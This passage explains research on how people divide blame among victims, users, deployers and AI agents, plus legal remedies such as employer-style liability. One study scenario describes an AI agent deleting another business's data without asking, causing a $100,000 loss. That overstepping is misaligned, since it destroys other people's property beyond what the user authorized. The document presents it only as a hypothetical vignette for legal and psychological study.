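Oddly, when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. They also blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when rain prevented the harm. Stuart and Kneer suspect that real victims make people look for a responsible human. The second difference only just reached statistical significance, and the study used a single story, so it needs repeating.

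*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested what happens when jurors are not allowed to blame the machine. The researchers recruited 199 American adults online and gave each two of four imaginary cases. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes old data without asking. Most of the data belongs to a neighbor's electronics store, which loses $100,000.

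Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36 percent gave the AI some fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

The table shows how one participant assigned blame in a case about a leaked manuscript, and two ways of redistributing the AI's share.

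| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer took the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

On a $100,000 loss, reducing the victim's damages by his own share of the fault would leave him with at most $75,000 instead of $90,000.

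Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 percent) shifted some of that blame to the victim or the user instead of giving the AI's whole share to the deployer. But that count includes people who merely scaled up their first answer. When compared with proportional scaling, 26 of 95 answers (27 percent) shifted extra blame to the victim or the user, and this lower figure is better evidence of a real shift. Some participants may still have simply changed their minds, since no comparison group answered twice without the new instruction. Unlike a real jury, the participants all had college degrees and worked alone.

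Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect their full damages from any careless deployer or user. That would help when blame shifts to a user with no money, but victims who are themselves blamed would still receive less.

Employer liability offers another solution. In a 2021 Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 percent passed the state's 60 percent threshold for making the employer liable for all the damages. If courts treated AI agents as employees for this purpose, jurors could keep blaming the machine and the judge could add its share to the deployer's. Based on the answers of the participant in the table, the victim would then have 10 percent of the fault and the deployer 55 percent.
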